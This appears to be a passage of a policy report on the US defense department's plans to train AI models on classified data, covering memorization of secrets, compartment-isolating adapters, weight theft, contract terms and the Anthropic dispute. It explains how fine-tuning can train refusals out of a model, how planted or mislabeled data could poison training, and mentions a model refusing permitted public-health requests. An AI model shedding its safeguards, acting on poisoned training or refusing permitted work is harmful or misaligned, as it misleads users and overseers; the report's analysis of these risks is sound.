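The results varied a lot between models. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47 percent of the secrets that had appeared five times and 88 percent of those that had appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B, from the same family, reproduced almost none at ten appearances but 62 percent at fifty. In a separate run with the same 50 secrets throughout, Gemma-2-2B reproduced none after one appearance and 98 percent after fifty.

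This pattern is bad for intelligence work because the most valuable facts tend to recur. A source who provides good information will appear in many reports. Engineers can delete duplicate copies of a report, but they can't as easily delete fifty different reports that mention the same person.

Rare secrets aren't necessarily safe either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency poorly predicted which personal details a model memorized. This is compatible with Noor and colleagues' finding, because they deliberately varied the number of repetitions, while in ordinary data repetition varies along with language, context and much else. *Unintended Memorization* also found that larger models reproduced more personal data in absolute terms, which matters because the Department wants to train frontier models and Noor and colleagues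 tested models with only one to two billion weights.

Their rates could overstate or understate the risk. An officer in another office usually won't know the text around a secret, so accidental leaks may be rarer than the tests suggest. But the tests count only exact matches, so an answer that gives an operative's job, city and travel dates without the name would not count as a leak.

Evaluators would also struggle to predict which secrets a model will reveal. Noor and colleagues tried three standard memorization scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best one scored 0.69 at identifying the secrets that the models later revealed. So evaluators would have to test the model for the actual secrets, which requires access to every compartment whose data is in the model.

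How much secret information a model stores depends heavily on the training method. Tan and colleagues hid secret codes in made-up personnel records and trained the same add-on weights in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, the weights stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, they stored none. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces itself, and the model never guessed an eight-digit code, just as it would hardly ever guess an operative's name.

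This suggests that the Department could teach a model a skill with much less risk by grading its answers than by having it imitate old reports. The evidence is thin, since the comparison used one small model and two artificial tasks. The model did store some information about its training examples during reinforcement learning on arithmetic, where it often produced the right answer by itself.

### Keeping compartments apart

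The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each access level. *DOMBA* (2024) calls this the basic approach, but points out that a model needs enough data, including restricted data, to be useful. A model that wasn't trained on the submarine reports can't leak them to the analyst who studies the missile unit, but it also can't learn any pattern that connects those reports to the unit. Finding such patterns is one of the better reasons to train on an archive.

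Add-on weights provide the same separation more cheaply. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains one add-on for each category of data and loads only those that a user is allowed to use. The researchers tested it with pages from 21 websites standing in for restricted collections. Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicted a document's text, was 1.9 with the right add-on and 28.2 without it.

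Their method also makes it practical to remove a document from a trained model, which is otherwise hard. Engineers retrain only the add-on that used the document, and that add-on has less than 0.1 percent as many weights as the full model.

Jayaraman and colleagues say such a system must guarantee that each answer uses only the general model and the add-ons for data the user is allowed to see. If the login system works, this is a real guarantee, which training a model to refuse does not provide.

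The difficulty is that many analysts have access to several compartments. When Jayaraman and colleagues ran several add-ons at once and averaged their effects, performance collapsed beyond two. Merging the add-ons beforehand worked better, but it too got worse as the number grew. The best results came from training a new add-on for each combination of compartments that users hold. For *n* compartments there can be as many as

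2ⁿ − 1

combinations, which is 1,023 for ten compartments and more than a million for twenty. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, which is surely right, since most combinations have no users. But *Permit* (2026) considers methods of this kind difficult to scale to fine-grained, layered permissions, and few organizations have finer-grained permissions than an intelligence agency. Engineers would also have to retrain and retest every add-on for each new model.

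*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method that uses a digital key to control access to private details. Requests with a valid key go to an add-on that can reveal those details, and all others go to one that hides them. In the paper's tests, the program always chose the correct add-on. But someone with a stolen key gets full answers until an administrator cancels it, and the method doesn't stop authorized users from misusing their access.

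Engineers can also filter the data before training, such as by masking names. Shaaban and Elmahallawy note that masking removes context and can make a model less accurate, and that other researchers have reconstructed masked details. Masking should work best when the model doesn't need the secret. For example, a model can learn to recognize hidden launchers without the name of the person who photographed them.

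Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that no single example can affect the model much. Suppose that *D* and *D*′ are two training sets that differ in one example, *M* is the training process, and *O* is any set of possible results. The guarantee is

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + *δ*

where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues set *ε* to 5 and saw no secret come out in 9,600 attempts. However, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 percent. VaultGemma-1B's fell from 54 to 32, which is no better than guessing among the test's three possible answers. Gemma-2-2B lost less, going from about 87 to 74.

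The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the perfect result suggests. With *ε* at 5, it allows one example to make an outcome about 148 times as likely, and a secret that appears in fifty examples has far less protection. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because it only makes leaks less likely, while a security rule has to hold every time.

The last option is to check each answer before the user sees it. A program can easily catch a name on a list, but it will often miss a paraphrase. It also needs a list of all the secrets, which would be valuable to any spy. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* tested a two-step design of this general kind, along with prompting and fine-tuning, and reports persistent errors, with models allowing forbidden requests or refusing permitted ones.

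The most promising combination is probably to filter the data heavily, use separate add-ons for a few large groups of users, and use retrieval to supply individual facts. The systems German describes give each analyst a separate secure library, and many erase the questions and answers when a session ends.

### Stolen weights, planted data and the model's own classification

Someone who copies the weights gets whatever secrets they contain and can question the copy for years without logging in or being noticed. Keys and output checks don't help, because they stay on the server. Add-ons are especially easy to steal because they are small. Tan and colleagues estimate that an add-on for a model with seven billion weights has about 40 million weights and could hold 10 megabytes of data. The file would fit on a cheap memory stick, although the thief would get only data from the compartments the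 add-on was trained on.

Emil Michael said in June that AI companies are responsible for protecting their models from exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). That makes sense for a commercial model on a company's own servers, but it leaves much more unresolved when a copy of the model is in an accredited facility and contains the government's secrets.

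An adversary can also corrupt the training data, possibly without breaking into anything. If a foreign army puts a decoy under a camouflage net and American analysts take it for a launcher, the photograph goes into the training set with the wrong label. If analysts discover the mistake later, engineers have to retrain the model. An insider who can add examples could do more damage, such as teaching the model to overlook one type of vehicle. Evaluators might catch such errors with test images from other sources, unless analysts mislabeled the same decoys in those images too.

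Someone then has to decide how secret the model itself is. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which prescribes a uniform system for classifying and protecting national security information, requires people who restate classified information in a new form to carry over its classification. It isn't obvious that a model's weights restate anything, but they can produce text that does. The cautious approach is to give the model the highest classification level and every compartment found in its training data, but then very few people could use it.

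Officials would face pressure to classify the model at a lower level. If tests found no leaks, an official could argue that a model trained on top secret reports is safe for people with secret clearances. Noor and colleagues warn against that kind of inference, since a model that shows no leaks in certain tests could still leak. Officials would normally consult a classification guide, which tells staff how secret each kind of information is. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand of these guides around the time of Obama's order, long before officials needed one for language models.

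### What could the Barrier Removal Board waive?

Hegseth writes in the Department of War memorandum that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Read strictly, this doesn't cover leaks between compartments. A model that gives an officer a correct and complete answer, including information the officer isn't cleared to see, isn't necessarily misaligned, since it may be doing exactly what the officer wants.

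Hegseth says the Department must remove "blockers" in areas including data sharing, security approvals, and testing and certification. He also wants staff to weigh risks and "equities" (his quotation marks) as if the country were at war. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests an agency wants to protect, such as the safety of a source.

He acts on this through the Barrier Removal Board, which Michael sets up. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and refer other obstacles to higher officials for a decision. Protections for classified data come from several sources, and the board has more power over some than others.

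| Protection | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of nuclear weapons designs | Statute (the Atomic Energy Act) | No |
| The duty to secure government computer systems | Statute | No, but it could waive many of the Department's procedures for doing so |
| Classification levels and need-to-know | Executive order | Almost certainly not |
| Compartments for intelligence sources and methods | Statute, executive orders and rules of the director of national intelligence | No |
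| Security approval procedures and Impact Levels | Mostly Department policy | Largely yes |
| Tests for leaks from a trained model | Department policy, if the Department requires them | Yes |

The need-to-know row depends on how "non-statutory" is interpreted. An executive order isn't a statute, so the term could literally include it. But a president's order binds Hegseth, and he can't give a board powers he doesn't have. Trump could change the order at any time without Congress.

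The statutes offer limited protection. A 1982 law makes it a crime to intentionally reveal a covert agent's identity to someone who isn't authorized to receive classified information. It doesn't clearly apply when a model gives the name to a cleared officer in an office that shouldn't have it, which is the case Mehta described.

The Department also has latitude to interpret the order without waiving it. Officials decide who needs to know what, so they could decide that everyone in a targeting unit needs to know whatever the unit's model contains, which would formally satisfy the rule. They are already reconsidering their own procedures, starting with the October pilot that Lawrence reported.

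So the board has the most power over the protections that matter most for a trained model. The older rules don't require anyone to measure what a model's weights have memorized. If the Department wants such a test, it will probably have to write the requirement itself, and the board could then waive it.

This is more awkward because Michael oversees the CDAO, settles its disputes with offices that won't share data, and is responsible for the board that can lift the rules. Hegseth doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or consult the office whose secrets are at stake, and an official could accept the risk for the whole system without having met the people named in it.

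### Accepting the risk in wartime

Defenders of the strategy can say that commanders accept risks all the time and that delay also kills people. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A model that finds a hidden launcher a day earlier may save a whole unit, and nobody will count the soldiers who die because its approval took 18 months.

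They can also point out that restricting information too tightly can be as deadly as sharing it too freely. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that agencies had failed to share what they knew, and it urged them to share more.

Hegseth has kept some safeguards, since his definition of responsible AI still requires secure and lawful use. Tucker also reported that the military's version of ChatGPT went through months of security testing, which suggests that approval isn't automatic, even for unclassified work.

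Critics can answer the argument from September 11 by pointing out that agencies then shared more widely, and in 2010 an Army intelligence analyst passed hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. The following year Obama ordered agencies to name a senior official to oversee the sharing of classified information and to set up programs to detect insider threats, according to Defense Daily. A trained model shared across compartments would again give many people access to far more than their work requires, and it would be harder to log what each person had seen.

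War also makes secrets more valuable. An enemy who learns where a submarine is can sink it, and a source whose name gets out may be killed within a day. The Department can't undo a leak like that the way it can fix a slow system a month later.

The wartime argument is strongest for mistakes that users notice. If a model produces a bad plan, a commander may spot the problem, and engineers can correct the model. But if a model's answer to an officer includes information from another compartment, the officer may not realize that it was secret, and the office that owned the information may never learn of the leak. That exchange would count as a success in the monthly reports on speed and use that Hegseth wants.

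Kane and Chaudhry's objection that a waiver can't produce a reliable test is especially serious here, because letting a model into service without a leak test, as the board can, doesn't make the model leak any less.

The defenders' case is therefore strong when everyone who uses a model is already allowed to read everything it trained on. Such a model can't leak information between compartments, and saving a few weeks on approval could be worth some mistakes. Their case is much weaker for a model that trains on many compartments and serves the whole Department, because officials can't yet estimate how much it would reveal, and retrieval can already give staff much of the benefit while officials find out.

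## On what terms would companies do the training?

Neither the Department nor any company has published terms for training models on classified data. The best guide is the existing terms for supplying AI to the military, which Hegseth tried to standardize in January.

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth redefines "responsible AI" under the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term used to refer mainly to limits the military put on itself, such as testing and human judgment, but he applies it mostly to suppliers. He wants models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". His order to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services is meant to remove such policies.

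Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Department's head of contracting policy sent buyers guidance in October on Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. The Department's own training could have trouble meeting the same standard, because a model fine-tuned on analysts' answers could reproduce their opinions. If an office trained a model on assessments that all assumed a foreign leader was bluffing, the model's answers would probably reflect that assumption, and a test for political bias might not catch it.

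### What "any lawful use" changes

A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may not do with its product. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department, describes Anthropic's policy for military customers. That policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An "any lawful use" clause removes prohibitions like these, leaving only those in the law.

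If an agency bought phone location records that are for sale to anyone and asked a model to work out which of several million Americans had attended a protest, it isn't clear that this would break any law. It would break the contract under Anthropic's policy, but under an "any lawful use" clause the company could object only by showing that the use was illegal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this problem with Emil Michael, arguing that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

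The law still forbids much. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires court approval for much of the spying agencies do inside the United States. An executive order limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, and the Posse Comitatus Act largely keeps the military out of domestic policing. The laws of war still apply to every strike, regardless of the software used to plan it.

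The legal limits on autonomous weapons are looser. The main rule is the Department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires thorough testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't ban such weapons. Hegseth can rewrite it, and in June the White House ordered him to update it within 90 days and review it every year. So a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" for weapons is agreeing to limits that the Department sets and can change.

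### The break with Anthropic

The Department made its first agreements with frontier AI companies before Hegseth's strategy. On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies could receive much less.

Anthropic was then the furthest ahead in military work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, the Department's security agency had also cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects. Both of Anthropic's prohibitions were in force at the time.

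In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum made this negotiating position a general rule. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts of contract language for three months.

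The Department became more worried about the restrictions after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning that "some refusal" by the software could put troops at risk in the next operation.

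On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that DefenseScoop describes as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions because the company was essential to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the supply-chain threat, which implies that Claude is too dangerous to use.

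Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation that afternoon and also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

The Department relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law at issue there. The Department had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but then conceded that Anthropic had no such access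 once Claude was on a national security system. Judge Lin noted that the Department could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

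Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though they differ sharply on the constitutional questions. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree. The full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld and the California ruling against the broader ban were apparently both still in force.

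The D.C. ruling could affect other suppliers more than the size of Anthropic's contract suggests. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company negotiating over training on classified data would know that it might lose much more than the contract by insisting on its own restrictions.

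### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language OpenAI published allows use for "all lawful purposes".

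OpenAI reconciles the two partly by citing existing law in the contract. The weapons clause prohibits the Department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI says later changes in the law won't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published text only partly supports this. On testing, it cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. The Department could argue that this means the policy in force at any given time.

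The two sides strengthened the surveillance terms on March 2 by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data. The ban covers the earlier example of the protest. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could matter a great deal for the training plan, because those agencies hold much of the most valuable data and would be obvious users of the trained models.

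OpenAI relies on technology as well as contract language. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people use a model). It says it won't supply models with the "guardrails off", and that its cleared engineers and safety researchers will stay involved. The company argues that this protects its red lines better than the usage policies other labs relied on.

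The comparison has some merit. The California court found that Anthropic's policy was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce through technology, and that Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used Claude. The monitoring program in Claude Gov scored the risk of each prompt, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. But Anthropic had trained Claude to behave safely, and some of that protection remained in the military version.

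### Why do reports count seven or eight companies?

On May 1 the Department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI earlier in the year. Oracle joined a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), so accounts based on that morning's press release list seven companies instead of eight.

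Even eight may overstate the number of finished contracts, because a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalizing the details. The list also mixes companies that make frontier models with ones that mainly provide cloud computing or chips. The announcement allows "lawful operational use", a phrase close to Hegseth's. The Department didn't publish the agreements, so we can't tell whether Google or SpaceX negotiated limits like OpenAI's. Michael had said on a podcast in March that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms".

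### What the contract papers show about training

In September, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents from the 2025 agreements and their later amendments, which it had obtained through a lawsuit. All four original agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the companies brief the Department on how well their models perform and what risks future models may bring. Besides the test datasets mentioned earlier, the Department may also give the companies briefings on missions and threats to "inform development / release of technologies".

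So the Department expected the companies to learn from it. A briefing can influence a product without any data entering a training set. For example, an engineer who hears that analysts struggle with blurry radar images could collect public radar images and improve the next commercial model. The contracts' "iterative refinement" of models could mean only this kind of indirect learning.

The papers don't show that any company trained a model on government data. But the government blacked out the descriptions of several items that the companies later agreed to deliver, and training could be among them. It also blacked out a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February agreement. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which could contain one.

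The disputed version of OpenAI's contract calls for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that it "never agreed" to this wording, and a Department spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. In another document, signed on February 6, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same version number. That doesn't settle which text the company accepted, and the government hasn't released the version it calls correct. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.)

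The dispute is much more about what OpenAI accepted than what the Department wanted. OpenAI says the Department proposed the language and removed it after the company objected. The government could resolve most of the remaining dispute by releasing the text under the "Mission Models" heading in the February 27 agreement.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but the phrase could also mean something more modest. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, a request any military would want a targeting tool to answer. The unredacted text doesn't specify which requests the model should accept, including the important question of whether it should accept uses that OpenAI says it prohibits.

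### Why training makes the terms more important

A usage policy can't make a model refuse anything. Refusals come mainly from training, so engineers can also train them away.

Suppose a model is asked to rank enemy radars for attack. It refuses 95 percent of the time and begins a useful answer 5 percent of the time. Engineers fine-tune it on an approved answer. The loss on the opening of that answer starts at −log 0.05, or about 3.0. When training has raised the opening's probability to 95 percent, the loss is about 0.05 and the model rarely refuses the request. The model's other refusals depend on many of the same weights, so the training may unintentionally weaken some of them too.

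Removing a refusal is often reasonable. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The same methods could also produce a model that helps to track Americans, depending on which examples someone puts in the training set.

Training on classified data affects each of the existing safeguards differently:

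| Safeguard | In ordinary use | After training on classified data |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the contract | Bind the Department, though the company may be unable to check | Need wording that covers the trained copy as well |
| Refusals the model has learned | Stay the same until the company updates the model | May weaken, by design or by accident |
| Classifiers outside the model | Can block a request or alert the company | Still work if the trained copy runs behind them |
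| Cleared company engineers | Can notice misuse | May notice less if government staff do the training |

The Department's engineers could weaken a model's safety training by training it further after OpenAI delivered it. To keep its promise about guardrails, OpenAI would need a say in the training examples or the right to test the resulting model. But O'Donnell's source said that company employees would see the classified data only in rare cases, so OpenAI might have to approve a training set that its staff couldn't read.

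In June, Trump made such terms harder to negotiate. The White House tells agencies in its memorandum to ensure that no company can disable a national security AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

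The rule is a sensible way to stop a supplier from switching off a system during a battle, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its classifiers. If an updated classifier starts to block a type of request, OpenAI has arguably prevented use of the system. Neither side has said whether they revised the agreement after June.

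### Who should set the limits?

The Department's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military fights because Americans can vote them out, unlike the head of an AI company. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote Michael as saying that no single company should hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

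Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, makes a practical version of the argument. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Officers planning a raid need to know beforehand what their tools will do. Michael also worries that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it hallucinates or ignores orders.

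But an "any lawful use" clause doesn't solve the problem that alarmed Michael in January. Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy inside the Department's systems, so deleting the policy wouldn't have stopped Claude from refusing a request in the middle of an operation. To prevent such refusals, someone would have to test the model on realistic requests and probably train it further. Michael's fear is a better argument for military training of models than for the clause, although more training also gives a rogue developer more chances to do harm.

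Anthropic accepts much of the Department's principle. Amodei wrote that the Department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two restrictions mainly by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets without a person and that the law was outdated. The reliability argument is similar to an aircraft manufacturer publishing a maximum load, which isn't an attempt to command the air force. Amodei also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

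That comparison works best when the manufacturer knows its product better than the customer does. If the Department trained Claude on thousands of secret examples, Anthropic's own tests would cover a different model from the one in use. The Department would have better evidence than Anthropic about what the trained version could do, and would have to take more responsibility for its failures.

Some OpenAI staff were unconvinced by the company's approach. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics engineering there, resigned in March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI have said much less about their terms, and neither answered The Intercept's questions.

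Critics outside the companies tend to distrust both the companies and the Department. Toh and Mullins trace the problem to a decades-long shift toward private suppliers of military technology, which would leave companies with great influence over war even if they all signed Hegseth's clause. Khlaaf agrees with the Department that corporations shouldn't make decisions about war that are the state's responsibility. But she thinks this also applies to loosening a model's guardrails, which the Department seems to want companies to do, and she doesn't trust companies to report the risks of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the contract papers cast doubt on the companies' "red lines", because the companies had already agreed to help build "autonomous systems".

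The democratic argument seems right about who should decide, but it supports the Department's position less than the Department claims. "Any lawful use" leaves many of the limits to the executive branch, which writes Directive 3000.09 and relies on its own lawyers to judge what is legal. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind the Department and every supplier equally, so no company would need its own. Until it does, a supplier that declines to sell for certain purposes isn't vetoing a military decision, as long as the Department can buy elsewhere. In January 2026 it couldn't easily, because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. The May agreements should make it harder to defend pressure on Anthropic on those grounds again.

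### Who would own the trained weights?

O'Donnell's source said only that the Department would own the data. Nobody has said publicly who would own the weights of a model trained on it.

The trained weights combine the company's work with the Department's, so owning the data doesn't settle who owns them. If engineers used LoRA, the company would presumably keep the original weights, *W*, which may have cost it billions of dollars to develop. The Department could reasonably claim the small add-on, but it would still need a license to run the trained model because the add-on only works with *W*. Full fine-tuning produces no separate add-on, though engineers could calculate the difference between the old and new weights.

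If the company left after a dispute like the one with Anthropic, the Department might own an add-on that it could no longer use. If the license let the Department keep running *W* for years, the company would lose much of its bargaining power, including its ability to end the contract over a forbidden use. OpenAI says it could terminate its current agreement if the government broke the terms, but it hasn't said what would happen to copies of its models then.

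No settled rule governs the terms on which companies would do the training. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators rushing to keep up with changing requirements for data ownership as contractors adopt generative AI. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, issued an AI policy for its new contracts before completing formal rules. The Department has published nothing comparable for training on classified data.

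Whether companies may learn from the trained weights is just as unclear, though secrecy rules limit the possibilities. A company couldn't move weights containing classified information to its commercial servers, even if it owned the weights. It also shouldn't use the trained model's answers to train a public one, because they could contain secrets. But its cleared engineers would remember which training methods worked and what kinds of mistakes the model made. Some of that knowledge might not be classified, and under the 2025 agreements companies were already expected to use what they learned about military needs.

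This could benefit the Department, because a better commercial model would need less extra training. It would also favor whichever company did the training first. A contract could require the company to share unclassified lessons with its competitors, but the company would probably ask for a higher price.

In Trump's June memorandum, the White House says it wants agencies to share customized AI "where possible" across the whole national security enterprise, including the intelligence agencies. A license that covered only the Department's military users would prevent this. OpenAI, for example, would have to negotiate again before the National Security Agency could use a version of its model trained on the agency's own files.

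## How much of the strategy had been carried out by December 2026?

By early December 2026, more than half of the Department's staff had used commercial AI models for unclassified work, which is the strategy's clearest public result. New models reached GenAI.mil months later than Hegseth had promised, and the portal had not yet moved onto secret networks when officials discussed it in September. No company was publicly known to have begun training a frontier model on classified data.

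Many of Hegseth's orders are hard to check from outside because they call for internal documents. He asked for data catalogs, hiring plans and the names of AI Integration Leads, but he didn't tell anyone to publish them. The table covers the orders that outsiders can at least partly judge.

| Order | Deadline in 2026 | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Send data catalogs to the CDAO | February 8 | Delivery unclear; in October the deputy secretary still complained of trapped data |
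| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | April 9 | Unclear; buyers got guidance on "truth-seeking" AI in October, but it was based on Trump's directives |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | July 8 | Seven companies had accepted such terms by May, according to Emil Michael |
| Demonstrate the seven projects | July 9 | GenAI.mil was already running; Swarm Forge and Agent Network had made public progress |
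| Deploy new models within 30 days of release | Continuing | Grok joined GenAI.mil seven months after Hegseth said it would |
| Measure usage and mission impact | None | Officials gave user counts and a few examples of time saved |
| Expand computing power | None | Michael requested money in May; capacity was still short in September |

### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Michael told senators at a May 19 hearing that 1.4 million of the Department's three million people had used GenAI.mil, compared with 80,000 users of generative AI before the portal (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). The count reached 1.5 million in June (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*,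 2026).

The official total then barely moved. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, was still using the figure of 1.7 million on September 22. But that same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million weekly users, based on another appearance by a top official. The number of people who use a system in one week can't be larger than the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have been quoting an old total, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people.

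Either way, someone who logged in once counts as a user. Mazol's estimate of about half a million "power users", who seem to use the portal nearly every day, is more informative. They make up about 29 percent of the 1.7 million users and a sixth of the whole workforce. That is a large number for a tool less than a year old, though Mazol presented it as his impression, not a measurement.

Some of the use also reflects pressure from superiors. When GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, Hegseth told every member of the Department to log in and use it immediately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and that people in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. In September one official told Vincent that staff could not bring a product into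 the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted people to learn a new skill, which is a sensible aim, but the server records the same activity whether or not the AI improved the product.

Users and leaders also seem to disagree about agents. A senior official said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and in July a CDAO team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build more. But the official who preferred a paid Claude account at home couldn't build any, and told Vincent that the portal had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model.

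They are probably using the word differently. The Department's announcement of its version of ChatGPT, quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), lists "custom GPTs" among the main features. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions, often with attached files. It can help someone fill out a travel form, but it can't submit the form without a connection to the travel system. Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, said in September that the Department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, so he seems to accept part of the complaint.

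When a senator pressed Michael at the hearing about the use of Claude in combat, he also described less progress than the user counts suggest, calling the Department's use of AI "very nascent" and "still very early days". He had a reason to play down the military's reliance on Anthropic at that moment, but his description fits what users reported better than it fits an "AI-first" force.

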